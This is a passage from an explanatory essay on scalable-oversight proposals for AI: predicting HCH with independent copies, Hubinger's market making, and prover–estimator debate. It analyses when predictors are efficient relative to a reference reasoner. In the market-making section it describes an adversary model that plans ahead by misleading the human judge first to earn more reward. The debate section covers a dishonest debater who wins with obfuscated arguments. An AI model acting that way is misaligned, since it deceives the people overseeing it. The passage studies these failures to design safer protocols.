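HCH combines a huge number of answers, which causes a separate problem. In one of Taylor's examples, a person's answers to two questions always add up to 1, but the AI doesn't know which answer is 1 and which is 0. For instance, Omar might approve exactly one remedy for a broken lamp, either a refund or a replacement. A predictor with no information about which he prefers should give each remedy a 50% chance of approval. Each forecast is then efficient relative to anyone who knows equally little about his preference.

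Suppose the system uses these forecasts to simulate Omar's two answers independently. It approves both remedies 25% of the time, exactly one 50% of the time and neither 25% of the time. The real Omar always approves exactly one, so the simulation is wrong half the time, even though each forecast was as good as it could be.

The average number of approvals is still 1, because averages add up regardless of how the answers are related. Someone who needs only the expected total can therefore add the separate forecasts. But the simulation implies a 50% chance that Omar will approve exactly one remedy, when the right forecast is 100%. Anyone who knows that he always chooses one remedy can foresee this error, so a combination of efficient forecasts can be inefficient relative to the same reasoner.

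The predictor may even know that the answers add up to 1. In principle, it could forecast both answers together, but Taylor's learner has no good way to find out which experts get such relationships right. An expert that treats the two answers as unrelated gives the same forecasts for single questions as one that knows they add up to 1, so asking one question at a time can't distinguish the two experts. Asking Omar both questions together would, but HCH may depend on relationships among thousands of answers. Even 1,000 questions form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. Taylor basically gave up on predicting large computations of this kind with untrusted experts, because an expert could change the relationships between answers in ways that short experiments would rarely detect.

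She proposed using the separate predictions anyway, as a procedure in its own right. The developers would replace each copy of Omar in HCH with an independent sample from the predictor. If the predictor doesn't know Omar's favourite colour, one copy may prefer blue and another green, so the result resembles a collaboration among many slightly different versions of him. It no longer predicts HCH's output, but it may still give good answers, since people with somewhat different tastes can work together. According to Taylor, Christiano was optimistic about this version but pessimistic about predicting HCH itself.

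The proposal needs each copy to be competent, and wrong answers can spread to everything that depends on them. A majority vote among several copies reduces random errors. If each copy is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right about 99% of the time. Voting doesn't remove a mistake that all the copies share, such as a bias toward a confident tone.

### Market making

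Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes replacing a market price with a model's forecast of what a person will believe after hearing arguments about a question. A second model, the adversary, supplies the arguments.

Suppose the question is whether an answer about deleting customers' data complies with the law. The forecasting model first predicts that Omar will end up 70% confident that it does. The adversary then shows him that the law changed last year, and the forecast falls to 25%. After any further arguments, Omar states his final belief. Training rewards the forecasting model for predicting this belief at every step, and the adversary for moving the forecast as far as it can.

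The adversary is like a trader who has information that the price doesn't reflect, except that it gains by giving Omar that information. This moves the forecast because his final belief will change. As training continues, the forecasting model should learn to start near 25% for questions like this one, since it can predict the argument about the new law.

If $F$ is Omar's final belief, $p_t$ is the forecast at step $t$, and $I_t$ is everything the adversary knows at that point, the goal is

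$$E(F - p_t \mid I_t) = 0.$$

The forecasting model is then efficient relative to the adversary, meaning the adversary can't predict which way any argument will move the forecast. Developers could use the first forecast, without running the rest of the procedure, as a prediction of Omar's reflective judgement, where reflection is defined as the exchange of arguments.

That should happen if training succeeds completely, which isn't guaranteed. If the forecasting model remains inefficient relative to the adversary, its first forecast differs from where the arguments would lead. Omar's final belief may also depend on when the arguments stop. For example, if the last argument is misleading, nobody has a chance to answer it.

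Hubinger argues that the adversary also has a reason to expose misleading arguments, because doing so moves the forecast too. This works only if Omar understands the exposure and finds it more convincing than the original argument. If he keeps believing a confidently stated falsehood whatever anyone tells him, a perfect predictor will forecast that he believes it.

The procedure also requires the adversary to optimize only for the current step, a property called myopia. Suppose the forecast is 50%, and an honest argument would move it to 80%, a gain of 30 points. The adversary could instead make a misleading argument that lowers the forecast to 30%, then correct it and raise the forecast to 80%, for a total movement of 70 points. A myopic adversary would make the honest argument, because it gains 30 points now instead of 20, while one that plans ahead would mislead Omar first. This plan would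 fail against an efficient forecasting model, because its forecast would already reflect the coming correction and stay near 80% throughout. But the model isn't efficient early in training, so developers need to make the adversary myopic, and it is hard to verify that they have succeeded.

### Prover–estimator debate

When the question in a debate is too large for the human judge, the two AI systems can split it into smaller claims until one is simple enough to check. But a dishonest debater can offer an argument with so many steps that neither side can find the wrong one. The honest debater then knows that the conclusion is false but can't show why, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

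*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes what the honest side has to do. Here, the prover is called Alice and the estimator Bob.

1. Alice splits her main claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each of them is true.
3. Alice picks one of the claims and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this for the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

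In simplified form, Alice's reward is the outcome minus the estimate, with the sign reversed if she says "too high", like Nadia's score in the test of Omar's predictor. Bob only needs estimates whose errors Alice can't foresee; he doesn't have to find the flaw in her argument.

Suppose Alice presents a proof with 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks a step and says "too low", she has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, so her expected gain is zero. If the judge treats the steps as independent, he will put the chance that they are all true at $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so Alice hasn't established her conclusion.

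Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as the opponent. Bob's estimates have to be efficient only relative to Alice, a reasoner with limited computing power. His estimates can be far from the truth as long as she can't tell the difference, as with the outcome-indistinguishable predictors that Dwork and colleagues studied. If she can tell, she can exploit his errors and may win with a false claim.

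The most important assumption is that true claims have stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose all 100 steps of Alice's proof are true, but Bob gives each a 99% chance. The conclusion then seems only 37% likely, and she can gain only one percentage point by challenging a step. If the protocol allows a tolerance of one point, it can't distinguish her honest proof from the flawed one, so it accepts neither. But if the conclusion needs only 60 of 100 independent pieces of evidence to be right, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% makes almost no difference, and an honest Alice can win.

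It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. A historical claim with many independent sources seems to have one, but a long mathematical proof seems unstable because one wrong step can invalidate it. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol may fail to establish it, which is safer than accepting a false claim but makes the system less useful.

The theorem is also about which strategies can win, and training may not find them. Bob could learn estimates that hold up against the Alice he trained with but contain errors that a later Alice can foresee. The protocol also ends with a person's judgement about a simple claim, so it is still vulnerable to the systematic human errors that Hilton and Irving tried to address.

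The following table gives the reference reasoner for each proposal and the consequence if the predictor is inefficient relative to it.

| Proposal | What the system predicts | Reference reasoner | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pseudo-genie** | The instructions a user would give | The user, with the case in front of them; perhaps an average graduate, if every catastrophic error would be obvious | The system acts on instructions that the user would never have given |
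| **Taylor's learner** | One person's answer to one question | The learner's own experts, one of which has to be right | The learner outputs a wrong answer when it should have asked the person |
| **Exact prediction of HCH** | The result of combining many answers | Anyone who knows how the person's answers are related | The combined result is wrong even if the forecast for each answer is right |
| **HCH with independent copies** | Each copy's answer, separately | The best available expert on each question | Errors that the copies share spread through the whole procedure |
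| **Market making** | A person's belief after hearing the arguments | The adversary that chooses the arguments | The first forecast is not where the arguments would lead |
| **Prover–estimator debate** | Whether each smaller claim is true | The prover | The prover profits from the errors and may win with a false claim |
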